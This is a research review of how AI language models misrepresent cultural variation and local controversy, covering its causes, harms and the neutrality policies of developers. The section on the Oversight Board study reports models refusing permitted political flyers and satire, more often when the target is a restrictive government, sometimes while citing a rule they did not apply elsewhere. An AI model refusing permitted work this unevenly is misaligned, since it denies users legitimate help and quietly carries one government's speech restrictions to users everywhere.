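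Newer models still underestimate how much countries differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared estimates from four models, including GPT-5, with survey results from 90 societies on how appropriate people find behaviour in 150 everyday situations. After a correction for sampling error in the survey, the models' estimates varied between societies about half as much as people's answers did. The study covered everyday norms rather than disputes over abortion or divorce, but its result resembles what researchers found on moral questions.

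### Disagreement inside a country

All these tests concern differences between countries. A model could know that Swedes accept homosexuality and Nigerians reject it without knowing that South Koreans are almost evenly split. When GPT-4 listed controversial topics by country, people in those countries only partly agreed with the lists, which suggests that its knowledge of divisions within countries is patchy.

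*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models make more mistakes about a country's values on questions that divide its people. It used 94 World Values Survey questions and 21 pairs of a country and a language, such as Kenya and Swahili. For each pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo answered every question three times in that language, on behalf of a citizen of the country. The researchers counted an error when the models' average answer was at least 50% above or below the real average.

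The study measured controversy by the standard deviation of people's answers. The researchers expected models to make fewer errors on controversial questions, because people argue about those online, which gives models more text to learn from. The correlation between controversy and error was negligible, whether they compared countries or topics.

This doesn't rule out a link, because the definition of an error depends on which end of the scale is numbered 1. If the real average is 2 out of 10 and the model answers 3, the difference is 50% of the real value and counts as an error. If the scale were reversed, the same answers would be 9 and 8, a difference of only 11%. On questions where 1 means "never justifiable", the rule is strictest for acts that nearly everyone condemns and more lenient for disputed ones, whose averages are closer to the middle. This could have hidden a tendency to make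 more mistakes on controversial questions. Kazemi and colleagues also compared only averages, which don't show how divided a country is.

The amount of text online mattered more. The lowest-resource languages had over five times the error rate of the highest-resource ones. A language's share of the world's websites, on a logarithmic scale, explained 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's error rate and 72% in GPT-4-turbo's. Error rates in low-resource languages were highest on security, ethical norms and political systems. Swahili and Hindi were exceptions, perhaps because so many Kenyans and Indians write in English.

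The link with online text is plausible, but its exact strength is uncertain. The researchers left out Mandarin, which has many websites but had an unusually high error rate, and including it would probably have weakened the correlation. The correlation was also weaker when they removed English, Spanish and Portuguese, which are spoken in many countries.

### Can training on surveys teach a model how a country divides?

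To predict whether a statement is controversial in a country, a model has to predict the whole distribution of answers. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained seven open models to do this, using World Values Survey results from 46 countries. It scored each prediction as 1 minus its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the actual distribution, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

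Training raised the average score of a small Llama 3 model from 0.61 to 0.82. The trained model did better on new countries (0.88 to 0.89) than on new questions (about 0.78). When the researchers replaced the country in each prompt with a random one, it still scored 0.79. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how people in general answer surveys, and only a little from learning how particular countries differ. Both the trained and untrained models predicted smaller differences between countries than there were in the survey. The test also left out the survey's questions about religious and ethical values, so the scores don't show how well the models would predict a country's split over abortion or divorce.

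*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured how much of the disagreement within countries remains when models predict individual people's answers. Each prompt described a real World Values Survey respondent in about 60 words, including age, sex, country, religion and general values. The models predicted answers to six questions in 12 countries. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so 100% means that the predictions varied as much as people's answers did. The last row of the table shows what the result would be if a model gave every person their country's most common answer.

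| Model | Exact answers predicted | Standard deviation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 50.3% | 122% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.0% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.0% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 48.2% | 60% |
| Tulu 3 70B, trained on the survey | 57.9% | 50% |
| Country's most common answer | 63.2% | 0% |

Ziaei trained Tulu 3, a fine-tuned version of Llama, on other questions from the survey. It then predicted the most answers correctly of the models in the table, but also lost the most variation. Its training rewarded correct guesses about individuals, and a model can get many of those right by predicting the typical answer for everyone. Gemini kept more variation, but that variation often didn't match the real answers, and its predicted distributions were further from the real ones than any other model's in the table.

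For a statement with two stances, contention equals four times the variance of the answers. If a model's answers have half the standard deviation of a country's real answers, they have a quarter of the contention, and an evenly divided country would appear split 93 to 7. This is only an illustration, because Ziaei's questions had four or ten options, but it shows how a moderate loss of variation can make a real dispute look like near-consensus.

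The loss varied widely by country. The trained version of Tulu kept 87% of the standard deviation in Britain and 73% in the United States, but 25% in Kenya, 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. The base Llama model, before any fine-tuning, had no such gap between Western and other countries. The gap appeared at the first stage of fine-tuning, which trained the model to follow instructions, and training on the survey widened it. Each country's figure is based on at most six questions, and every prompt was in English.

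The models failed most clearly on whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The trained model and GPT-4o both predicted 1, "never justifiable", for all 1,544 respondents in 11 countries. The real average in Kenya was 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95, so many Kenyans gave answers well above 1. Answering 1 is defensible as a moral judgement, but it describes Kenyan opinion poorly. The models may be failing to separate the answer they should give from the answers other people would give.

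### How much narrowing is unavoidable?

A model that makes one best guess per person inevitably loses some variation. Two Ethiopian men of the same age, religion and general outlook can disagree about homosexuality, but a model given only those facts has to make the same guess for both. Ziaei estimated that an ideal predictor with the same descriptions would keep about 31% of the standard deviation on average. The trained model kept much more than that in Western countries but less in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so there it lost differences that the descriptions could have helped it predict.

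Conventional statistical methods also reduce the variation in opinion. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that language models kept about 85% of the variance in people's answers, compared with 72% for a standard statistical predictor. But on a scale running from independence to unification, the models predicted only 23% of answers exactly, compared with 56% for the statistical predictor. A model can therefore preserve the overall amount of disagreement without correctly predicting who disagrees about what.

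Models can also predict a dispute where few people disagree. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested three models on two survey questions about vaccines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% of people would disagree with a statement on vaccine safety, eight times the real share. GPT-5.4-mini's predicted answers were too similar, with only about a quarter of the real variance on each question. On the other vaccine question, it put 86% of people in the middle category.

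Asking a model directly for the distribution of answers avoids repeated best guesses. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that this generally predicted American opinion better than simulating people one at a time, which often produced the same answer repeatedly. But the direct method tended to overstate disagreement within political groups, especially among liberals. When Ziaei had GPT-4o state a distribution for the question about wife-beating and then drew answers from it, the missing variation returned, but the share of individual answers it predicted correctly fell by 12 percentage points. That loss is acceptable when the goal is to learn how divided a country is, since this doesn't require knowing which side each person takes.

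## Where do the cultural assumptions come from?

Cultural assumptions can enter a model through the text it learns from, the examples and human judgements used in fine-tuning, or the principles its developer writes down. The developer's country may affect all of these. Companies publish little about how they build their leading models, so the best experiments use small open models, and most research on commercial models can only compare finished products.

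### Training text

A base model learns to predict how documents continue, so the views it expresses most often are the ones most common in its training text. Suppose 80% of the passages about divorce present it as ordinary and 20% present it as shameful. A model that predicts such passages well will present divorce as ordinary about four times as often as it presents it as shameful, even if most people in the world consider it shameful.

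Developers take much of the training text from the web, where they collect mostly English. The people who write online are also not a representative sample of those who speak a language. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models factual questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number, without naming a country. In languages other than English, 50% of responses contained the American answer. The figure would have been 26% if the American answer had appeared only where it was also a correct local answer.

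Among countries that share a language, the models favoured those with more speakers. Spanish answers over-represented Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras and Bolivia. However, population explained only 41% of the variation between countries. Differences in how much people write online might explain some of the rest, but the researchers didn't measure them.

The amount of text in a language also seems to affect a model's cultural assumptions. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked eight models 1,320 open questions about culture in 24 languages. The questions, such as what values shape family life, didn't name a place, so the model had to choose one. The models named an average of 157 countries or regions in English but only 38 in Amharic. Across the 24 languages, the number of places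 named had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the language's share of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. This fits the larger errors Kazemi and colleagues found in languages with little online text. But widely written languages also tend to have speakers in more countries, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of the amount of text.

When the models named a country where the prompt language wasn't official, five of the eight chose Japan most often, two chose the United States, and one named both equally often. English dominance alone doesn't seem to explain the preference for Japan, since it would lead models to default to English-speaking countries.

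Another test did find an Anglo-American default. When *DiSCo* (2026) had six models choose between answers from 12 cultures, they chose British or American answers 35% of the time, about twice what an even spread would give. The paper attributes this shared pattern to unbalanced training text, but all six models had been fine-tuned, possibly in similar ways, which could also explain it. The same objection applies to the language pattern shared by all the models in the study by Amayuelas and colleagues.

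### State media and answers about China

To show that text causes an assumption, researchers have to change the text and nothing else. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this as part of six studies in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*.

The researchers first checked whether Chinese state-coordinated media, meaning news that the state scripts or selects, appears in training data. They collected about 531,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl, for five-word sequences that also appear in these articles.

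About 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the state's wording reached the dataset through other websites.

Companies don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in GPT and Claude models. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. So their training data probably included this material.

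The third study tested causation. The researchers chose Llama 2 13B, an open 2023 model with very little Chinese in its original training text, and continued its pre-training separately on three sets of Chinese documents, using up to 64,000 documents for each version. They then gave every version the same fine-tuning in English. The table shows how the versions answered one question in Chinese.

| Additional training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
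|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Random web documents, without state-coordinated media | Yes |
| State-controlled news that the government had not scripted | No, it is a hybrid |
| Government-scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of the model that had received only the fine-tuning. If the extra text had no effect, each model would give the answer more favourable to the Chinese government about half the time. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version did so almost 80% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how much more favourable its answers were.

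All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so some of the effect comes from Chinese writing in general. But the scripted news had the strongest effect, even compared with unscripted news on similar topics from the same years. Because the versions differed only in the added text, that text must have caused the difference. The effect also remained after the English fine-tuning, so fine-tuning doesn't simply erase what a model learned in pre-training.

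The effect was strongest in Chinese but spread to other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese. It spread more weakly to English. So text in one language can influence answers in another, and the influence depends partly on how much written material the languages share.

The experiment can't show how large the effect is in a commercial model, because the Chinese articles came after all the other pre-training text, and text used late in training tends to affect a model more. A leading model would be trained on those articles mixed in with far more material. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but this doesn't remove the problem.

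If training on Chinese text makes a model more favourable to China's government, the effect should be stronger when users write in Chinese. To test this, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language each prompt was in. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On other questions, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

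Newer and larger models showed the pattern too. With an AI judge, the figure was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus, both from 2024. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. The researchers later replicated the difference between Chinese and English prompts with models that were new in 2026.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where press freedom was lower, GPT and Claude models tended to answer more favourably about the country's government and leaders in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation. People in countries with little press freedom may also write more cautiously about their governments, and their posts would push a model in the same direction as state media.

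All six studies are about governments and leaders, not moral issues such as divorce. The mechanism could still apply to moral questions, because churches and campaign groups also publish large amounts of consistently worded text. Waight and colleagues found signs that public health advice on vaccine schedules influences models in a similar way, but they did not test religious or moral writing.

### Fine-tuning and human feedback

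Fine-tuning often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers may then have people compare pairs of answers, and adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. The people who write the examples or choose between answers can pass on their own sense of what a normal answer is.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* provides the strongest evidence on survey opinions. It reports that nine models moved away from Nigerians' answers and towards Americans' during fine-tuning. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested which stage of fine-tuning narrows a model's cultural references. They asked eight pairs of base and fine-tuned models their open-ended questions in English. After fine-tuning, six of the eight models named more countries in total, but the United States and Japan made up a larger share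 of the answers.

They measured how evenly each model spread its answers between countries, using a form of entropy that runs from 0 (always the same country) to 1 (an even spread). This entropy fell in seven of the eight pairs. They then tested OLMo, a family of open models whose developers also release the versions saved between training stages.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished |
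|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

In these models, most of the narrowing happened during supervised fine-tuning. Later training, including human feedback, reversed half of it in the largest model and much less in the others.

Comparing the same model before and after a training stage gives good evidence of whether that stage changed its answers, but it doesn't show which training examples were responsible. The researchers also warn that a base model continues text while a fine-tuned model answers a request, so some of the difference may come from how each handles a prompt.

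Country mentions are also a poor substitute for ratings of contested statements, because a model can name Japan without reflecting Japanese values. It might choose Japan for a question about traditional dances and still rate divorce as most Swedes would. Across the eight commercial and open models tested in 24 languages, Japan generally led in mentions but came only third or fourth on politics and history.

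Mor-Lan and colleagues found that fine-tuning made American answers more common in every model family they compared. But fine-tuned models also gave more answers to each question, and the measure counted any response that included the American answer. When asked in Korean for the international phone code, one model gave Korea's code first and then added those of the United States and Japan. Adding the American code after Korea's is a different mistake from giving a Korean user only the American code.

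Across the models, the increase in total answers correlated at 0.95 with the increase in American answers. Much of the apparent shift towards America may therefore come from listing more examples, although using America as the usual example is itself a bias. Fine-tuning also tended to reduce the imbalance between countries that share a language, so it can broaden some assumptions as well as narrow others.

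These results are compatible with an influence from training text. A model learns many possible answers in pre-training, and fine-tuning changes which ones it gives by default. The bias is hard to attribute to one stage, since fine-tuning might favour an American answer only because the base model had already learned it so well.

### Written principles

Some developers write down principles and use them in training, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution. These principles could add a cultural stance by stating a value, such as equal treatment, or by treating some topics as controversial and others as settled. Or they might only describe a stance the model had already learned from its training text and example answers.

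Tests of a finished model can't show which of these explanations is correct. Suppose two companies start with base models that rate homosexuality 6 out of 10. The first company's example answers raise the rating to 10, and its principles have no further effect. The second company's example answers leave the rating at 6, and its principles raise it to 10. Both finished models give a rating of 10, and both companies' principles support tolerance.

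A match between a model's ratings and its developer's principles is weak evidence that the principles caused the ratings, because the people who wrote the principles may share the assumptions of those who wrote the training text and example answers.

When Pourdavood removed the survey instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's ratings barely changed. This test can't show whether the cultural assumptions came from written principles used in training, because the model would have kept anything it learned from them. The model is also older than Anthropic's 2026 constitution, so its ratings can't simply be attributed to that text.

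In a proper test, researchers would give several copies of one base model the same example answers, then train all but one of the copies, each on a different set of principles. They might train one copy to respect religious tradition, for instance, and another to put individual choice first. If the copies then rated divorce or homosexuality differently, the principles would be a cause. Outside researchers could do this with an open model, but the result might not carry over to a commercial one.

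### The developer's country

A company in Beijing and one in California may train their models on different text, hire different people to judge answers and face different laws. Any of these could contribute to differences between models from the two countries, and comparing the finished models can't separate their effects.

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) compared 19 models from 2024 or earlier. Each model described 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then judged in a new conversation how favourable each description was. This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is, because the first prompt is just a request for information.

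Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while models from Arab countries were less favourable. The largest differences between American models asked in English and Chinese models asked in Chinese were that the American models were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because both language and developer differed, this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

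Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures with progressive views, and xAI's Grok to those who stressed national sovereignty. In China, Baidu's model leaned more towards China and Russia, and Alibaba's towards the United States and Europe. So a company's own choices or its target market can matter as well as its country.

The differences could also come from the judging, because each model rated its own descriptions. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, since most developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

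In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) separated the effect of language from that of the developer's country. They asked two American and two Chinese models to write texts on 60 political issues, using matching English and Chinese prompts. Another model classified each text as supportive, neutral or critical. The table shows the percentage of supportive texts minus the percentage of critical ones, so a positive number means that more texts were supportive than critical.

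| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen 3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

When prompted in English, all four models wrote more critical texts than supportive ones on China-related issues. Prompting in Chinese shifted the balance towards support, especially for the Chinese models, but the prompt's language still made more difference than the developer's country. On US-related issues, the developer's country mattered more. The American models wrote more supportive texts than critical ones in both languages, and the Chinese models did the opposite.

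Over all 60 issues, language had a slightly larger average effect than the developer's country, at 0.066 compared with 0.056 on a version of the Jensen–Shannon measure. The evidence for the language effect is also stronger, because Lim and Röttger changed the language themselves and can say that it changed the answers. They couldn't do this with a model's country of origin, and two models per country are too few to rule out other differences between the companies as the cause.

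The choice of issues may also have affected the results. The China-related issues came from American news and the US-related ones from Chinese news, so both lists probably contain many subjects on which one country criticises the other. Governments also usually have a greater interest in policy towards Taiwan or Tibet than in sex before marriage, so a developer's country could strongly influence a model's answers about those policies but barely affect its ratings of statements about premarital sex.

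In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) studied more everyday values by asking two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website. For example, the American models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree. When the researchers scored the answers on Hofstede's six cultural scales, the American and Chinese models differed on all six in the same direction as American and Chinese people do in surveys.

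The main comparison used only statements on which the two groups of models gave different answers. If, for example, they had agreed on 230 of the 281 statements, the results would reflect only the other 51, and the groups would look much further apart than they were. But this selection doesn't explain why the differences between the groups of models matched the differences between people on all six scales. If the scales were independent, all six would match by chance only once in 64 tries. Some statements count towards several scales, though, so the evidence is weaker than that.

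Similarly, Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that Western models put autonomy first, while Chinese models favour harmony. These findings seem to conflict with those of Luther and Brown, whose tests placed DeepSeek's models far from Chinese survey answers. Both can be true, because a Chinese model may be closer to Chinese opinion than an American model is, yet still be closer to American opinion than to Chinese opinion.

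### What experiments have established

Experiments show that training text and fine-tuning can each change a model's assumptions. The evidence on training text is more specific, because Waight and colleagues varied the text's content and measured the effect, but it is limited to the Chinese government and a small model. The evidence on fine-tuning covers more models and includes survey opinions, but it doesn't identify which examples or human judgements caused the change. Experiments also show that the language of a prompt changes the answers, but the claim that training text causes this in commercial models is an inference.

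Only correlational evidence links models' cultural assumptions to the dominance of English, differences in who writes online, press freedom and the developer's country. The evidence that written principles shape these assumptions is even weaker, because a constitution and a model can agree without either having influenced the other. No experiment has yet measured how much each factor contributes to a commercial model's rating of a disputed moral statement.

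## What harm can follow, and how should a model treat local controversy?

A model can misjudge local controversy by presenting a disputed statement as settled or a settled one as disputed. Both mistakes mislead users about what the people around them think, but they harm different people. Adapting a model to local opinion is not a simple fix, because the model may also adapt to local censorship.

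### Who pays for each mistake

Americans disagree about the death penalty, but Claude Sonnet 4 rated it 1, "never justifiable". If a student in Ohio asks an assistant whether the death penalty is ever right and gets an equally plain no, the student may conclude that the question is settled. The answer harms Americans who support the death penalty by leaving out their view, and the student misses arguments that a neighbour could have made.

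This mistake can also harm people who never use the model. Two of the models that Ziaei tested failed to identify any of the Kenyans who think wife-beating can be justified. A charity that used such predictions to plan a campaign against domestic violence would conclude that nobody in Kenya needed persuading, and women in violent homes would suffer as a result.

Presenting a statement as controversial in a country where most people agree about it does a different kind of harm. Few Swedes object to homosexuality, so a gay teenager in Malmö who asks whether something is wrong with him, and gets two evenly weighted sides, is left with the false impression that his neighbours are divided. The same answer could be dangerous in Nigeria, where almost everyone objects and the law punishes same-sex relationships, because a young man who believes that opinion is mixed may confide in the wrong person.

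A model can accurately describe a country where opinion is settled and still fail its minorities. The 4% of Nigerian adults who do not object to homosexuality number in the millions, and more may hide their views. A model that only describes Nigerians as considering it wrong leaves these people out. They may need to know both how hostile opinion is and that many people, in Nigeria and abroad, disagree with it.

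A model can avoid these mistakes about the state of opinion without adopting the majority's view. It can report that nearly all Nigerians disapprove without agreeing with them. A plain no on the death penalty might be the right answer under the epistemic criterion, by which good reasons decide whether a question is open. But the model would still mislead the student if it implied that Americans agree.

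### When local restrictions travel

The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews how Meta moderates its platforms, tested how ten models from six companies treat criticism of governments (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). In March 2026, the Board asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board sent every request in English from an internet address in Australia.

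The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. A flyer or poem that failed to criticise its target also counted as a refusal. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries. That estimate is imprecise because it is based on only ten countries (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 27).

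The average also hides large differences between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer critical of Donald Trump in all five attempts, and likewise for King Charles III, but wrote none critical of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When it refused, it sometimes cited a policy against such material about any political leader, though it had not applied that policy to Trump. Models can avoid this kind of gap, as the last three in the table did.

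When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, the models refused 41% of the time for both restrictive countries and the others. When they did answer, they were more likely to say no if asked whether there were good reasons to protest against a restrictive government. Of 232 such answers, 133 came with reasoning that mentioned risk, so many seem to express concern for the user's safety more than approval of the government.

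The same concern could explain some of the refused flyers. The prompt stated that there was a protest in the country concerned and did not place the user in Australia. Refusing to write a flyer against the king for a protest in Thailand may keep someone out of prison. The Board illustrates the harm with demonstrators in Brisbane, who face no such danger, but none of its prompts described them. The limerick prompt mentioned no protest, and most models refused it less often than the flyer. A fairer test would include the locations of the user and the protest in the prompt.

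Refusals about Taiwan are harder to explain by safety concerns, because Taiwan protects free speech. It still had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive countries. The models may have learned that Taiwanese politics is sensitive, perhaps because China claims the island. The Board could not determine the cause of any of these differences.

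Even so, the study shows what could go wrong if a developer told its model to respect whatever is sensitive in each country. Laws, official complaints and a lack of open criticism are easily found signs of sensitivity, and a government that punishes its critics produces all three. The model would then give users everywhere less help criticizing that government than criticizing a tolerant one. This could happen without any government asking for it. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the researchers who traced Chinese state media in training data found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

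The Board recommends that companies tell users when a law or government pressure has affected an answer, and name the country responsible. It also notes that social media companies sometimes block material only in the country whose law forbids it. An assistant could do the same, which would protect the demonstrator in Brisbane but not one in Bangkok.

### Do slanted answers change users' opinions?

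One-sided answers would do more harm if they changed what users believe. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) warns that a model can undermine users' independence by arguing more persuasively for one side. This warning is a reason for concern, but it doesn't measure how much models influence users.

Harrison (2025) describes a study by Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias when models discussed contentious topics. Many of the models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted.

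People can notice a slant without being influenced by it. They may discount an answer that they see leans left, and a subtler slant could have more effect because nobody notices it. The reactions of Republicans and Democrats also can't show how people would react in Nigeria or Indonesia, where the main disagreement may be between religions or generations instead of parties.

Measuring influence requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to read either a slanted answer or a neutral one. Researchers would record people's opinions before and after, and again some weeks later to see whether any change lasted. They should run it both where the statement is disputed and where it is settled, because the same shift has different consequences. A shift of seven percentage points would reverse the majority in South Korea, where 56% call homosexuality unacceptable, but would still leave 89%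 objecting in Nigeria.

If assistants influence opinion, they probably do it mostly through ordinary questions. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, public policy or social issues, but users ask whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. A parent who asks how to respond to a gay son may not think of the reply as political.

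### How developers define neutrality

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025, and both built them around American politics.

The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic appears in five versions, from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A GPT-5 model scores every answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

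- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions pulled the models away from neutrality more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including those about recipes and code, show signs of political bias. If ChatGPT's users discuss politics about as often as Claude's American users, the estimate would allow for bias in up to roughly one political response in 575. That rate is still low, but it depends on the test's American idea of bias.

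OpenAI took many of the test's topics from the platforms of the main American parties and began with American English. It acknowledges that bias can vary across languages and cultures. It also says early results showed the same main kinds of bias across regions, and infers that the test works globally, but it gives no figures. The inference is weak even if the early results hold up, because models could make the same kinds of mistake everywhere while the disputed topics differed by country. Before a test can penalise one-sided coverage, someone has to decide which questions have several legitimate answers, and a list based on American party platforms may not suit South Korea or Nigeria.

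Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair comes from opposite sides, such as a request for an essay in favour of a policy and another for an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge, checked whether a model gave both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two sides evenly in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 Maverick in 66%. Other judges gave broadly similar results.

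Anthropic states that the test focused mainly on current American debates and did not assess international politics. This omission matters because Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 94% on the test, refused 59% of the Oversight Board's requests about restrictive countries and 16% of those about permissive ones. These results do not contradict each other, since the two tests used different instructions and tasks, and a model can treat Republicans and Democrats alike while treating critics of Trump and critics of Xi very differently.

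American assumptions also appear in the character traits that Anthropic has used in training. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to avoid taking sides on topics including abortion rights, gun control, immigration policy and social justice. Gun control is a central dispute in American politics, but it would be unusual on a list written in Japan.

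The companies' general rules are less tied to one country. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks for several perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus" and notes that what people consider appropriate on controversial subjects "may vary across regions and cultures". Businesses can adjust Claude's defaults, so a Jordanian newspaper could ask for something different from a Swedish school. But in the passage on political topics, Anthropic does not specify whose consensus counts. Sweden and Nigeria, for example, have opposite consensuses on homosexuality, and there is no worldwide consensus.

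OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it calls its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The 2025 version discussed in *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* included the rules "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". More recently, OpenAI has promised to represent "significant viewpoints" fairly. If a viewpoint's significance depends on how many people hold it, applying that phrase across countries also requires deciding which population to count.

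### Four policies for the same question

A developer could hold its model to one standard everywhere. The best argument for this is that people keep their rights even when their neighbours or rulers object. The Oversight Board bases its standard on international human rights law, which strongly protects political criticism, and on United Nations principles under which companies should honour human rights even when local demands conflict with them. The Board argues in *An Export We Don’t Want* that restrictive laws in one place are now linked to harm to people's rights "no matter where they live". A single standard would prevent that harm and let users predict what the model would do.

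However, human rights law leaves many moral questions open. Under it, a company should not help silence a dissident, but it offers little guidance on whether gambling or casual sex is wrong. The right to free expression also protects people who say that homosexuality is immoral. Whoever writes the standard must fill the gaps, probably with familiar values. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, makes this objection to Claude's constitution, calling the document aggressively WEIRD because it centres on individual privacy, autonomy and wellbeing. Anthropic concedes in the constitution that its approach is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions".

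Matching the local majority would stop a company in California from deciding what Indonesians should think about gambling, and by definition it contradicts the fewest people in each country. But those are the people whom the majority already outvotes and sometimes punishes. The policy also requires a definition of "local". A Nigerian Muslim and a Nigerian Christian are both in the national majority on homosexuality but often disagree about alcohol. Majorities also change, as Kenyan opinion on divorce has since 2013.

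The model could instead describe who disagrees and by how much, without adding a verdict. This avoids both of the mistakes described above, and anyone can check the answer against a survey. It suits a journalist or a newcomer to a country well. It is less useful to a woman deciding whether to leave her husband, because she did not ask how many Indians would approve. Some readers will also take "most people here think so" as a reason to agree. In practice, models describe disagreement poorly from memory, especially disagreement within African countries, so a model would have to look up survey results and warn users where fear may have distorted people's answers.

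Finally, the model could follow the values that users state. People in the same country differ greatly, so someone's own words are a better guide to what they care about than their nationality. OpenAI already lets users adjust how ChatGPT responds, and says in *Intellectual freedom by design* that these settings "don't change the facts". A Catholic and an atheist could then get different advice about divorce but the same information about divorce law. However, the model might only reinforce what users already believe, and OpenAI's own test counts amplifying a user's political stance as bias. Other people may also need protection from the user's values, such as a daughter whose father wants help forcing her to marry. Many users never state their values, which leaves the model with its default.

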